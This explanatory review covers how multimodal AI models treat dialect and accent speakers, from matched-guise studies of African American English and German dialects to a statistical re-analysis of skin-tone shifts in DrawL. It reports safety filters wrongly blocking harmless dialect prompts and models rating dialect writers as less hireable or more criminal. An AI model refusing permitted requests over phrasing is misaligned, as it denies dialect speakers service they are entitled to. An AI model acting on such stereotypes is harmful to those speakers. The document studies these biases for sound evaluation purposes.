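# Testing multimodal AI models for differential treatment of dialects and accents before release

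## Language varieties, multimodal models and testing before release

Multimodal AI models take in or produce text, images, video and speech, and people address them in many forms of the same language. Differential treatment occurs when a model's output differs systematically between requests that differ only in dialect or accent. For example, *DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test prompts for image and video generators, pairs "brand new sneakers" with "brand new kicks", which means the same thing in African American English.

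A designer who typed in both prompts would want to know whether both pictures show shoes or one shows somebody kicking, whether any people in them look different, and whether a safety filter blocked only one of the prompts. The designer cannot answer these questions from two pictures, because an image generator starts from random noise and can draw something new each time. The designer needs many images from many such pairs of prompts before a difference between the results means much.

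### Varieties, dialects and accents

A language variety is any form of a language that a group of speakers shares. The term is neutral and covers both standard and non-standard forms. A dialect is a variety that differs from others in vocabulary, grammar or pronunciation, and its speakers may share a region, a social class or an ethnic background. An accent is a variety's pronunciation. The term also covers how people pronounce a second language, such as how a native Mandarin speaker pronounces English.

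A typed prompt can show differences in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. Vocabulary differences are the easiest to see. A British speaker may say "loo" for bathroom, and a Singaporean may say "sotong" for squid. Grammatical differences are subtler. *DrawL* (Williams, Fitzmorris and colleagues, 2024), a study of image generation, gives the example of "a person with a pig who real cute", where African American English lets the speaker drop the "is". It also gives "a person who be camping in the winter", where the uninflected "be" marks something the person does often. Pronunciation differences appear mainly in speech but can also affect spelling. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) cites "talmbout" for "talking about" from Twitter posts.

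Most studies compare other varieties with Standard American English (SAE), the socially favoured variety in the United States, which some papers call Mainstream American English. Its status comes more from institutions than from grammar. Yang (2026) points out in *The Dialect Tax* that governments and schools favour standard dialects, which gives their speakers opportunities. Harvey and colleagues note that some linguists regard SAE as a construct of professional and academic settings that nobody speaks as a natural variety.

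African American English (AAE, or AAVE in some papers), which many Black Americans speak, is the variety that researchers on this topic have studied most. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California set off a national argument by deciding to recognise it and take it into account when teaching Standard English. The Linguistic Society of America responded in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) that the variety is "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and that it is incorrect to call it slang or broken English. Much of the public was calling it lazy or bastardised English at the time, but the Society's vote was unanimous, according to *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, a Discover article by one of the linguists present. The Society added that people distinguish "languages" from "dialects" mostly on social and political grounds. For example,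 Swedish and Norwegian are called separate languages although their speakers generally understand each other, and some Chinese varieties are called dialects although their speakers do not.

A well-formed request in AAE has a definite meaning, so when a model fails to follow it in testing, the user's English is not at fault. People also misunderstand AAE, sometimes with serious consequences for the speaker. Harvey and colleagues describe a Louisiana Supreme Court case in which a suspect asked the police for a "lawyer, dawg", and an opinion from the court treated the request as an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog".

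Dialect bias also occurs outside English. More than 40% of people in Germany speak a regional dialect. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired sentences in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, with their standard German counterparts. They found that every text model they tested attached negative adjectives to dialect speakers.

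### Where a variety enters each kind of model

The user's language variety reaches an image or video generator through the written prompt. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of numbers, which guide the generator as it turns random noise into a picture. If the encoder was rarely trained on "sotong" paired with pictures of squid, its numbers for that word will guide the generator badly. Commercial products often add other components, which may include a language model that rewrites the prompt before it is encoded, a text filter that rejects forbidden requests, and an image filter that checks the result. The rewriter and the text filter both process the user's own wording, so dialect can affect what they do before the generator starts.

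In models that answer questions about images, an image encoder processes the picture, and a language model combines the result with the user's typed question to write an answer. A picture of a jacket is the same whoever asks about it. The user's language variety appears in the question, which the language model interprets using whatever patterns it learned from its training text.

Models that listen and speak come in two designs. The older design transcribes the speech and then passes the transcript to a text model. An unfamiliar accent can cause transcription errors, so the text model receives the wrong words. Even a correct transcript can preserve the speaker's dialect grammar and vocabulary. A speech language model processes the audio directly, so it receives the speaker's accent along with the words. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), a test of such models, therefore separates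 bias triggered by the content of an utterance from bias triggered by the sound of the voice. When the voice triggers the bias, two people can read out the same sentence and get different answers.

These kinds of model are becoming less distinct, since some recent "omnimodal" models handle text, images, audio and video in one system. A good result on one type of input does not carry over to the others. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four omnimodal models and found fairly small gaps between demographic groups on images and video, but large gaps on audio. The study compared groups by age, gender, skin tone, language and country of origin, but not by dialect, so it supports testing each type of input separately but does not estimate dialect effects.

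### Evaluation before release

A pre-release evaluation is a test that a developer runs, or lets others run, on a model before the public can use it. The developer's staff do most of this work because they have the model first. Harvey and colleagues designed a dialect audit that requires only sending a system queries and reading its replies, so that internal auditors, external auditors and ordinary users could all carry it out. But outsiders usually can't query a model until release day, so only the developer can always test earlier.

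The results also depend on whether testers examine the model itself or the finished product. Harvey and colleagues, following earlier work on auditing, call the first a model audit and the second an application audit. An image generator might do well in a model audit and still fail dialect speakers once the company puts a badly trained text filter in front of it.

Developers publish test results in a system card or model card, which also describes the model's risks and safeguards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea, proposing a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues objected that biases in face recognition and other systems had come to light only after release, when the people affected reported them. They compared this with car safety, where engineers introduced crash-test dummies with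 typical female characteristics only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. They proposed breaking down test results by group, and by combinations of groups, instead of reporting one average. Their example categories were race, geographic location, sex and skin type. Test results could be broken down by language variety in the same way.

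CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an expert review of AI risks, notes that tests before release do not always predict how a system behaves in the real world. Finding no differential treatment across a few thousand test prompts would be some evidence that a model treats dialect speakers equally, but it could not replace checks after release.

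### Four forms of differential treatment

In the most familiar form of differential treatment, the model misunderstands requests more often in one language variety than in another. Zhou and colleagues gave the image generator DALL-E Mini the prompt "A man driving his whip". "Whip" means car in African American English, and "driving" makes that fairly clear, but the model produced the wrong images. Harvey and colleagues found a similar failure in Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. On the page for a jacket, Rufus correctly answered "is this jacket machine washable?" but responded to "this here jacket machine washable?" with links to other jackets.

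Newer models still perform worse on some dialects and accents. Yang tested eight language models, including GPT-5.5, on reasoning questions in SAE and AAE and found weaker performance on AAE in every model family and at every size. For speech, *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports an audit of the voice model gpt-realtime-2, which answered 93.8% of spoken questions correctly for speakers with a General American accent and 88.1% for speakers with a Mandarin accent. The gap in accuracy is moderate, but the model gave nearly twice as many wrong answers to speakers with a Mandarin accent.

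An image model can produce what the user asked for but depict people differently depending on the dialect of the prompt. Williams and colleagues found that small changes to African American English grammar in prompts shifted the skin tones of people in Stable Diffusion's images, even though the prompts did not mention race.

A model may also judge speakers differently depending on their dialect. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models pairs of tweets in AAE and SAE and asked about the writers. According to Harvey and colleagues, the models linked the AAE tweets with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality. Harvey and colleagues also criticise the data because the crowdworkers who wrote the SAE versions often removed swearing and informal language, so part of the effect may come from those changes instead of dialect.

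Recordings avoid that difficulty, because every speaker can read the same text. Lin and colleagues used recordings of 406 second-language English speakers reading the same paragraph, and gave 12 audio models tasks such as suggesting hobbies for the speaker or reviewing the speaker as a job candidate. In six models, the suggested hobbies varied with the speaker's native language to a statistically significant degree. Only one model showed a significant shift in the job review on these recordings. The size of the problem therefore depends a good deal on the task.

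Wrongful blocking happens when a safety filter rejects a harmless request because of how the user phrased it. The usual measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a filter flags. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) describes a prompt for a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. An open-source text filter that flags anything above 0.5 scored the SAE version at 0.07 and an AAE version at 0.69. The versions don't match exactly, because the AAE one also calls the bed "all messed up", but both requests are harmless.

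A designer has to measure these four things separately, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. Lin and colleagues found that refusal rates hardly differed between accents, even for models whose answers differed in content, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed the difference.

### Two kinds of harm

A difference in output is not necessarily harmful. To describe what harm it might do, researchers often use the taxonomy in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms in them into five types, two of which come up frequently in work on dialect.

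Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. Shelby and colleagues divide it into alienation, increased labour, and the loss of a service or its benefits. They illustrate increased labour by quoting a speech recognition user who said, "I modify the way I talk to get a clear and concise response." A test that measures only whether users eventually get what they want would miss this extra effort.

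Representational harm occurs when a system reinforces the low standing of a social group, for example by stereotyping its members, demeaning them or leaving them out. It can occur even when the system works well. An image generator might produce an attractive, accurate picture for every prompt and still draw dark-skinned people mainly when the prompt is in African American English. Williams and colleagues describe such a model as acting as if there were "no need to generate a black doctor unless a black person asks".

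The remaining types are allocative harm (lost opportunities or money), interpersonal harm (damage to relations between people, including violations of privacy) and harm to society at large. Allocative harm can occur when somebody acts on a model's judgement, for example by using the model to screen job applicants.

Poorer understanding and wrongful blocking are mostly quality-of-service harms, and changed judgements about a speaker are mostly representational harms. Changed depictions are harder to classify. Williams and colleagues count them as both, because users who notice the pattern may change their own language to get the pictures they want.

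### The suggestion to test for dialect

The proposal to make dialect part of pre-release testing comes from the last sentence of the conclusion to *DrawL*. Williams and colleagues suggest that adding sociolinguistic analyses like theirs to the standard evaluations that designers run before release "may be worth considering", so that differential treatment across varieties does not further entrench harmful biases. The original sentence is garbled. It begins with the slightly stronger claim that addressing the harms "may require" such analyses, then runs into the weaker phrase. On either reading, the researchers do not say how large a difference would be too large, or that a bad result should delay a release.

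Their caution fits their earlier argument, in which they leave open whether the effect is a fault. They reason that a model trained on captions people wrote in their own dialects might be expected to connect a dialect with its speakers, and that some users might welcome the result.

Later recommendations are firmer. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) recommend thorough assessments before companies deploy language models in applications that advise the public. They put real conversations before questions about medicine, law, benefits, politics and pay, and found that two text models' answers varied with the ethnicity, gender and age of the person who had held the conversation. Those people differed in what they talked about as well as in how they wrote, so the study supports testing with real users' language but cannot show how much dialect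 alone contributes. Kim and colleagues want developers to report robustness to dialect as a separate result alongside accuracy and coverage, but they do not specify whether testing should happen before or after release.

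## How the language component treats dialect and why ordinary bias tests miss it

Researchers have studied dialect in more detail in text models than in image or speech models. Most multimodal models contain a text encoder or a language model, so the text results are a sensible place to start, but they may not apply to image and speech models. An image generator's text encoder is not used to judge whether a writer is lazy, and a speech model receives a voice, which text experiments do not include. Only experiments with images and voices can show whether a prejudice found in text also affects these models.

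### Matched-guise probing

In the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' traits. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) replaced the listeners with language models and the recordings with tweets.

The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) and paired each with a version in Standardized American English (SAE) that had the same meaning. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" was paired with a version that begins "I am so happy". They put each version separately into a prompt that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word.

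They then gave each adjective *x* a score:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x \mid \text{AAE}_i)}{p(x \mid \text{SAE}_i)}$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs, and the fraction compares the adjective's probability after the two versions of tweet *i*. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the AAE version and 0.1% after the SAE version, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. If the average logarithm over all pairs is above zero, the model links "lazy" more with AAE, and if it is below zero, more with SAE. A common adjective does not score higher just for being common, because the score compares the same word in two contexts.

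Small changes to a prompt can shift a model's predictions, so Hofmann and colleagues used nine wordings. They also repeated the experiment with AAE and SAE tweets that did not match in meaning, since speakers of different dialects often write about different things. The results were broadly similar whether or not the tweets matched in meaning.

The study covered twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so its numbers are out of date. The five adjectives that GPT-2 linked most strongly with AAE were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". For GPT-4 they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

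Hofmann and colleagues compared these lists with surveys from 1933 to 2012 in which Americans chose adjectives to describe African Americans. The models' adjectives were closest to the 1933 answers and, on average, more negative than those in any of the surveys. The comparison is not entirely direct, because the people surveyed were describing a named group, while the models were describing whoever wrote a tweet. People may also judge a dialect more harshly than a group they are asked about by name.

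A further experiment answers part of Harvey and colleagues' objection that the crowdworkers who wrote the SAE versions changed more than the dialect. In the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used software to insert AAE grammar into ordinary published sentences, so that no crowdworker's editing could affect the result. Sentences with at least three AAE features produced stronger stereotypes than sentences with one. The researchers also ran controls with other dialects and with garbled text, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors could explain the AAE results. According to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, preliminary tests on Indian and Appalachian English found similar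 but weaker biases.

### Hypothetical jobs and court cases

Hofmann and colleagues used the same method to test whether dialect affects decisions. For employment, they replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models were slightly less likely to link an AAE speaker with any job. The jobs they linked least with AAE, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly require a degree. Those they linked most with AAE included cook, soldier, guard and several jobs in music and entertainment. Across all the models, jobs more strongly linked with AAE tended to have lower prestige, but the relationship was not statistically significant for GPT-3.5 alone.

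To test bias in criminal justice decisions, the researchers described a trial in which the only evidence was one of the tweets, presented as the defendant's statement. They compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", adjusted for how likely each word was without a tweet, and counted the likelier word as the verdict. The verdict was "convicted" 68.7% of the time when the statement was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. In another experiment, the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the sentence was either life or death. The sentence was death 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for SAE.

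The results behind these averages vary considerably between models. Hofmann and colleagues report a much larger gap in convictions for GPT-4 (49.8% against 35.3%) and almost no gap for the largest version of GPT-2. Two of the smaller models chose the death sentence more often for SAE than for AAE.

None of these results comes from a model making real decisions. Courts don't convict people on the basis of unrelated tweets, and the researchers oppose using models this way. A real hiring tool would also see a CV, which could weaken the effect of dialect, although the effect might persist if the tool also read applicants' social media posts. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, notes that audits often report which groups a model links with which occupations without showing that those links affect decisions. The wording and format of the questions matter too. In *The Audit Decides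 the Verdict* (2026), the effects of the measuring instrument rivalled the demographic bias that the audit was meant to measure. The court figures are therefore good evidence that dialect alone can change a model's choice, but poor evidence of how often it would do so in a working product.

### Why a test that names groups would pass such a model

Hofmann and colleagues also repeated the adjective experiment with race stated outright, replacing the tweets with descriptions such as "Black" and "white". GPT-4's five strongest associations with Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The same model linked AAE with "suspicious" and "aggressive". The researchers call associations with a named group overt stereotypes and those with its dialect covert stereotypes.

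Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers they rate highly, may be part of the explanation. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, and rated the top adjectives from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable).

| Average favourability of top adjectives | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
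|---|---|---|
| Race named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| AAE text, race not named | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The small change in the bottom row is not statistically significant. Human feedback seems to have greatly improved what the model produced about Black people as a named group but barely changed how it treated their dialect, so the gap between the two more than doubled. This compares only one pair of models, but the mechanism is plausible because raters can easily recognise an insulting statement about Black people and are less likely to notice that a model has called somebody lazy because of a missing "is".

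An ordinary bias test contains no African American English (AAE), so it never triggers a model's prejudice against the dialect. A tester might ask a model to describe a Black person and a white person, or give it two identical CVs with different names, and check whether the answers differ. GPT-4 would have done well on the first test, because training had already improved its answers to questions that mention race. A good score shows that the model treats a named group well, but is little evidence of how it treats a user who writes in that group's dialect. Hofmann and colleagues observed that developers commonly tested for overt but not covert racism, and warned that falling overt scores could convince developers that they had solved the problem.

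Larger models predicted AAE text better and showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that understands a dialect well is free of prejudice against it.

### Newer models

The best test of this argument on newer models is *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026). Törnberg asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no questions about the people who wrote or appeared in short texts. One experiment changed only the person's name, and the other changed only the dialect.

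All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more hireable than people with typically white names, by an average of 3 percentage points. But they all rated the writers of AAE texts as less hireable than the writers of matching SAE texts, by an average of 30 points. Törnberg points out that an audit that tested only how names affect hireability ratings could make these models appear unbiased, or even biased in favour of Black applicants.

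Tests with names do detect some bias. Eighteen models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points. But the effects of dialect were mostly far larger. Models were 77 points less likely to call an AAE text professional in tone, though "professional" partly means following the conventions of workplaces that favour SAE. The hireability gap is harder to explain this way. Törnberg's dialect experiment used only 35 pairs of texts, constructed by applying a list of AAE features, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

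Two other replications had similar results. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused the original 2,019 pairs and had three models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The SAE versions scored higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones, but many of the differences were small. The largest was in how articulate the text was, and the one in determination was negligible. Gaps generally grew when the researchers showed a model both versions at once. They also tried training one model to give both versions the same scores, which narrowed the gap for about half the traits and widened it for others.

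Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, asked three models to choose between software engineer and janitor for the writers of 15 pairs of sentences, with one sentence of each pair in African American English (AAE) and the other in Standard American English (SAE). Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of the AAE sentences and 8 of the SAE ones, while Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini showed little or no difference. Some of the pairs differ in more than dialect, which can affect the results when there are only 15. For example, "I am exhausted after working all day" became "I be tired as hell after workin all day", which adds a mild swear word.

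Models can also favour SAE when they aren't judging a speaker. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared how six models rated two continuations of the line "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room", although the second fits the dialect better. Over the whole set of examples, all six preferred SAE. In a product where a language model rewrites the user's prompt before sending it to an image generator, this preference could cause the model to remove the dialect.

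### Seven German dialects

Prejudice against AAE is tied to the history of race in the United States, but a study of German dialects by Bui and colleagues suggests that other dialects face prejudice too. They took 50 Wikipedia texts in each of seven varieties: Low German, North Frisian, Saterfrisian, Ripuarian, Rhine Franconian, Alemannic and Bavarian. They used GPT-4o to translate the 350 texts into standard German, and a native speaker checked and corrected the results. They then tested nine open models and GPT-5 Mini.

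Each prompt introduced two writers, one using dialect and the other standard German. In the association task, the model assigned ten adjectives to one writer or the other. The adjectives covered six traits that Germans associate with dialect speakers, such as being uneducated, careless or rural. A score of 1 meant the model always followed the stereotype, 0 meant it had no systematic preference, and −1 meant it always did the opposite. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated".

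In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then recommended, for example, which of them should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the decisions about education, which means about 95% of those decisions followed the stereotype. Across both tasks, including prompts that named the dialect and prompts that used it, only 10 of 240 combinations of model and trait showed no significant bias.

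Friendliness was the only positive trait on the list. The models tended to call the dialect writer unfriendly in the association task, contrary to the human stereotype, but treated dialect writers as friendlier in the decision task. The two tasks can therefore produce opposite results for the same trait, which is another reason not to treat an association score as a prediction of behaviour.

Bui and colleagues checked whether the models were just reacting to odd-looking text by giving them standard German with about half the words randomly altered. For every trait except friendliness, the models were more biased against real dialect than against this garbled text. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family, as in the AAE experiments.

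These scores are probably higher than they would be if the models judged one writer at a time, because each prompt forced them to divide the traits between two people. The texts are also unusual, since Germans mostly speak their dialects and seldom write encyclopedia articles in them. Neither point explains why the models so consistently assigned the worse traits to the dialect writer.

Bui and colleagues also found that bias usually increased when they described a writer as someone who writes in a dialect instead of showing a sample. With AAE, Hofmann and colleagues had found that naming the race made the models' associations more favourable. One likely reason for the difference is that developers have trained models to avoid racist statements but have paid little attention to statements about Bavarians. A test would have caught the German bias if it named dialects, but not if it covered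 only race, sex and religion. Relying on naming alone would still be risky, because when Kondapally and colleagues labelled tweets as AAE or SAE, the label reduced the bias in two of their three models as long as the models rated one tweet at a time.

### Following dialect through the language model

Whether a model is prejudiced about speakers is separate from whether it performs equally well in each dialect. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang found weaker model reasoning in AAE and also examined a language model stage by stage to look for the source of the gap.

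The paired texts might not mean the same thing, so Yang used a model to turn each text into a list of numbers and compared the lists, with 1 meaning identical. The AAE and SAE versions of real tweets scored 0.92 on average, while unrelated texts scored 0.41. This rules out large differences in meaning, but the comparison could easily miss a changed detail in a maths problem.

Another possible cause was the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces, called tokens, that a language model processes. A common word such as "building" may be a single token, while "buildin" may take several. Yang found that AAE needed about 0.07 more tokens per word than SAE. But Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than SAE, so the pattern doesn't hold for non-standard varieties in general.

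To test whether the extra tokens caused the errors, Yang made nine models read every text one character at a time, so that both dialects were split in the same way. If the splitting had caused the errors, the gap in accuracy should have shrunk. It grew in five models and shrank in four, with no significant change overall. Yang reports in the introduction that the control narrowed differences in how the models processed the input, but reports no systematic narrowing in the results. The accuracy finding is the same in both sections. The control rules out the way a tokenizer splits the user's question as the main cause. The tokenizer could still contribute, because the models learned from text split in the usual way and may have kept the effects.

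Yang then compared gradients, the sets of small adjustments that training on a text would make to a model's internal numbers. The gradients for the AAE and SAE versions of the same question were less alike (0.35 on a scale where 1 is identical) than those for two unrelated questions in SAE (0.57). So a model can learn different things from two texts that have the same meaning but are in different dialects. This doesn't show that AAE is a special case, since deleting 15% of the characters from an SAE text had about the same effect. AAE was also harder for the models to predict, whether or not they went on to answer the question correctly, so difficult questions don't explain the difference.

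After this first stage of training, developers often use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers so that the main model can learn to produce better ones. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer to the AAE and SAE versions of each question. Eight gave significantly different scores for the two versions, but the direction varied by subject. They tended to score the answer higher when programming questions were in SAE and when logic and planning questions were in AAE, though the differences were small. When Yang scored single tokens without context, those found only in dialect text got higher scores than those found only in SAE. These results rule out a simple penalty on dialect words, but they give no reason to expect reward models to correct the gap left by earlier training. Yang varied only the dialect of the question, so the experiment doesn't show how reward models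 score answers written in AAE.

The gap remains in the finished models. On 1,200 questions in maths, logic, programming and planning, GPT-5.5 answered 91.1% correctly in SAE and 88.0% in AAE when it could reason step by step, which means about a third more wrong answers for the AAE user. Without step-by-step reasoning the scores were 63.3% and 59.6%, so reasoning raised accuracy in both dialects without closing the gap. Yang also tested misspelled and translated text, which lowered accuracy by about 1 point at most, compared with about 3 points for AAE. The models are therefore unlikely to do worse on AAE merely because it looks unusual.

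Yang's evidence supports the claim that differences are measurable at every stage, but not the stronger conclusion that the disadvantage builds up at every stage. Yang did not train any models, so the study can't show which difference causes the wrong answers or whether removing one would help. The work on gradients and reward models also used open models, and commercial developers may train theirs differently.

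It is also unclear how closely the paired texts resemble what people write. Yang's texts in Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English came from software that applies grammatical rules to SAE. Such software can put more dialect features into a sentence than a speaker would. Hofmann and colleagues found that denser features produced stronger stereotypes, so synthetic text may exaggerate a bias. The software can also leave out features that real speakers use, as *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues, and the text can then understate the bias. Yang recommends collecting new pairs from native speakers and having their communities check them.

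## How the dialect of a prompt changes the people in generated images

A prompt such as "a doctor about to perform a surgery" doesn't specify the doctor's skin colour, so an image generator has to supply one. In *DrawL*, Williams and colleagues tested whether changing a prompt's grammar, but not its meaning, affects the skin colour of the people in the images.

### Nine features and 1,821 pairs of prompts

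The researchers took nine grammatical features of African American English (AAE) from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, a database that records which features occur in which dialects. They assumed that AAE speakers are darker-skinned on average than speakers of Standard American English (SAE), so they expected AAE prompts to produce images of darker-skinned people.

The researchers started with prompts that employees of a partner company had typed while testing an image generator. Many of these had no people in them, so the researchers rewrote them. "Dog doing chemistry", for example, became a prompt about a person doing chemistry. The lead author, a native speaker of both dialects, then wrote an AAE version of each prompt by changing or deleting no more than two words, which gave 607 pairs. The researchers wrote each pair in three forms, about "a man", "a woman" and "a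 person", to make 1,821 pairs. They generated four images from every prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, for a total of 14,568 images.

An automatic classifier scored the people in the images on the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). To compare the scores for the two dialects, the researchers used Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly two sets of categories are associated. The usual formula is:

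$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(r-1,\; c-1)}}$$

Here *n* is the number of scored people, *r* is the number of dialects (2) and *c* is the number of tones (10). χ² is a sum over the 20 combinations of dialect and tone. Each term is the squared difference between the actual count and the count expected if dialect made no difference, divided by the expected count. The smaller of *r* − 1 and *c* − 1 is 1, so in this experiment V is the square root of χ²/*n*. V is 0 if both dialects produce the same mix of tones and 1 if they have no tones in common.

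If there were only two tones, lighter and darker, and half of all the people had each, a V of 0.272 would mean that 36% of people in the SAE images and 64% in the AAE images had the darker tone. With ten tones, many other patterns can produce the same V, because the formula ignores the order of the tones. V also has no sign, so researchers have to look at the distributions to see which way the tones shifted.

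Across all nine features, the association between a prompt's dialect and the people in the generated images had a Cramér's V of 0.272, which Williams and colleagues call moderate. The strength of the association varied greatly between features. Prompts in African American English produced images of people with darker skin.

| Feature | SAE wording | AAE wording | V | Skin in AAE images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
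| "Finna" | is about to break | finna break | 0.730 | Darker |
| Completive "done" | climbed | done climbed | 0.437 | Darker |
| Habitual "be" | camps | be camping | 0.410 | Darker |
| Missing "is" | who is real cute | who real cute | 0.247 | Darker |
| "Ain't" | is not quite right | ain't quite right | 0.197 | Lighter |
| Quotative "all" | and says | and is all | 0.146 | Not stated |
| Double negative | won't ever end | won't never end | 0.144 | Darker |
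| Double modal | should slow down | should ought to slow down | 0.139 | Lighter |
| Invariant "don't" | it doesn't look | it don't look | 0.105 | Contradictory |

The paper reports darker skin for "don't" in one passage and lighter skin in another. The abstract also states that dialect shifted the gender of the people in the images, but the results section gives no figures for this.

Williams and colleagues describe their changes as affecting only syntax, but the largest effect came from "finna", which is a distinctive word as well as a grammatical feature. The features with the next two largest effects also put a short word where SAE wouldn't have it. Leaving out "is" adds no word and had a smaller effect. This pattern fits a finding by Zhou and colleagues. When they applied AAE grammar to 300 prompts for three other image generators, a score of how well the pictures matched the prompts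 fell by no more than 1.5%. They suggest that text encoders respond more to a prompt's words than to its sentence structure. The small drop also means that a test of whether a generator draws the right scene could easily miss a change in who appears in it.

At least one of the published example pairs differs in more than dialect. The SAE prompt for invariant "don't" describes a person doing chemistry and says "it doesn't look like they know what they are doing". The AAE version changes "doesn't" to "don't", but it also changes "they" to "she". The pronoun alone could change the person in the image, so the small result for "don't" is hard to interpret.

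### Which effects could be chance

Williams and colleagues chose V over a significance test on the grounds that sample size doesn't affect V. This holds for the true strength of an association, but not for an estimate from a limited number of images. Two random samples rarely have exactly the same mix of tones, and because V can't be negative, these chance differences tend to push the estimate above zero. When there is no association, χ² averages (*r* − 1)(*c* − 1), which is 9 here, and V averages roughly the square root of 9/*n*.

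The paper doesn't give the number of prompts for each feature. If the researchers divided the 607 pairs evenly, each feature had about 67 pairs. With three subjects, two dialects and four images per prompt, that makes about 1,600 images per feature, or about 540 for one feature and one gender. Assuming one person per image, chance alone would produce these values:

| Comparison | Images | Average V from chance | V that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
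|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 14,568 | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| One feature | about 1,600 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| One feature and one gender | about 540 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The overall result of 0.272 is about eight times the 5% threshold, so chance does not plausibly explain it. The same is true of the results for "finna", completive "done" and habitual "be", and very probably of the result for the missing "is".

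The weaker results are less certain. Invariant "don't", at 0.105, is right at the threshold. Double modals, double negatives and quotative "all" are above it, but chance alone would produce a V about half as large on average. Subtracting 9/*n* from V² before taking the square root removes most of this inflation and lowers all three values to between 0.12 and 0.13.

These figures assume that the researchers divided the prompts evenly. A feature with only 30 pairs would have 720 images, and the 5% threshold would rise to 0.15, which is above all three. The calculation also treats every image as independent, although four images from the same prompt probably resemble each other. If the four were so similar that they provided only as much information as one, the threshold for an average feature would be 0.20, just above the result for "ain't". Using the same scenes in both dialects lowers the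 threshold, because the scenes then contribute less to the difference between the two groups. We can't tell how far these two effects cancel out without the individual scores.

The results for each gender are noisier still. Of the 27 combinations of feature and gender, six are below 0.18 and could easily be chance:

- For men, they are double modals, double negatives, quotative "all" and invariant "don't".
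- For women, the only one is quotative "all".
- For "a person", the only one is invariant "don't".

The evidence that gender changes the model's sensitivity to dialect is weak. Williams and colleagues count at least moderate effects (a V of 0.2 or more) for four features with men, seven with "a person" and eight with women, and suggest that the model may be less sensitive to small changes in wording when it generates men. After the same correction for chance, the counts are three, six and six, so men still have the fewest. But in the same table, "finna" and completive "done" had larger effects for men than for women, and V over all features was higher for men (0.288) than for "a person" (0.251).

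### Why "ain't" might lead to lighter skin

Double modals and "ain't" shifted skin tones in the opposite direction from what Williams and colleagues expected. They explain this by noting that white Americans also use these features. Both are pervasive in Ozark English, spoken in parts of Arkansas and Missouri where about 91% of people are non-Hispanic white, and in Southeast American English, spoken in a region where about 60% are. If the model learned from captions people wrote in their own dialects, it may have linked "ain't" with white speakers as well as Black ones. The researchers add that the features with at least moderate effects are not documented as pervasive in dialects associated with lighter-skinned people.

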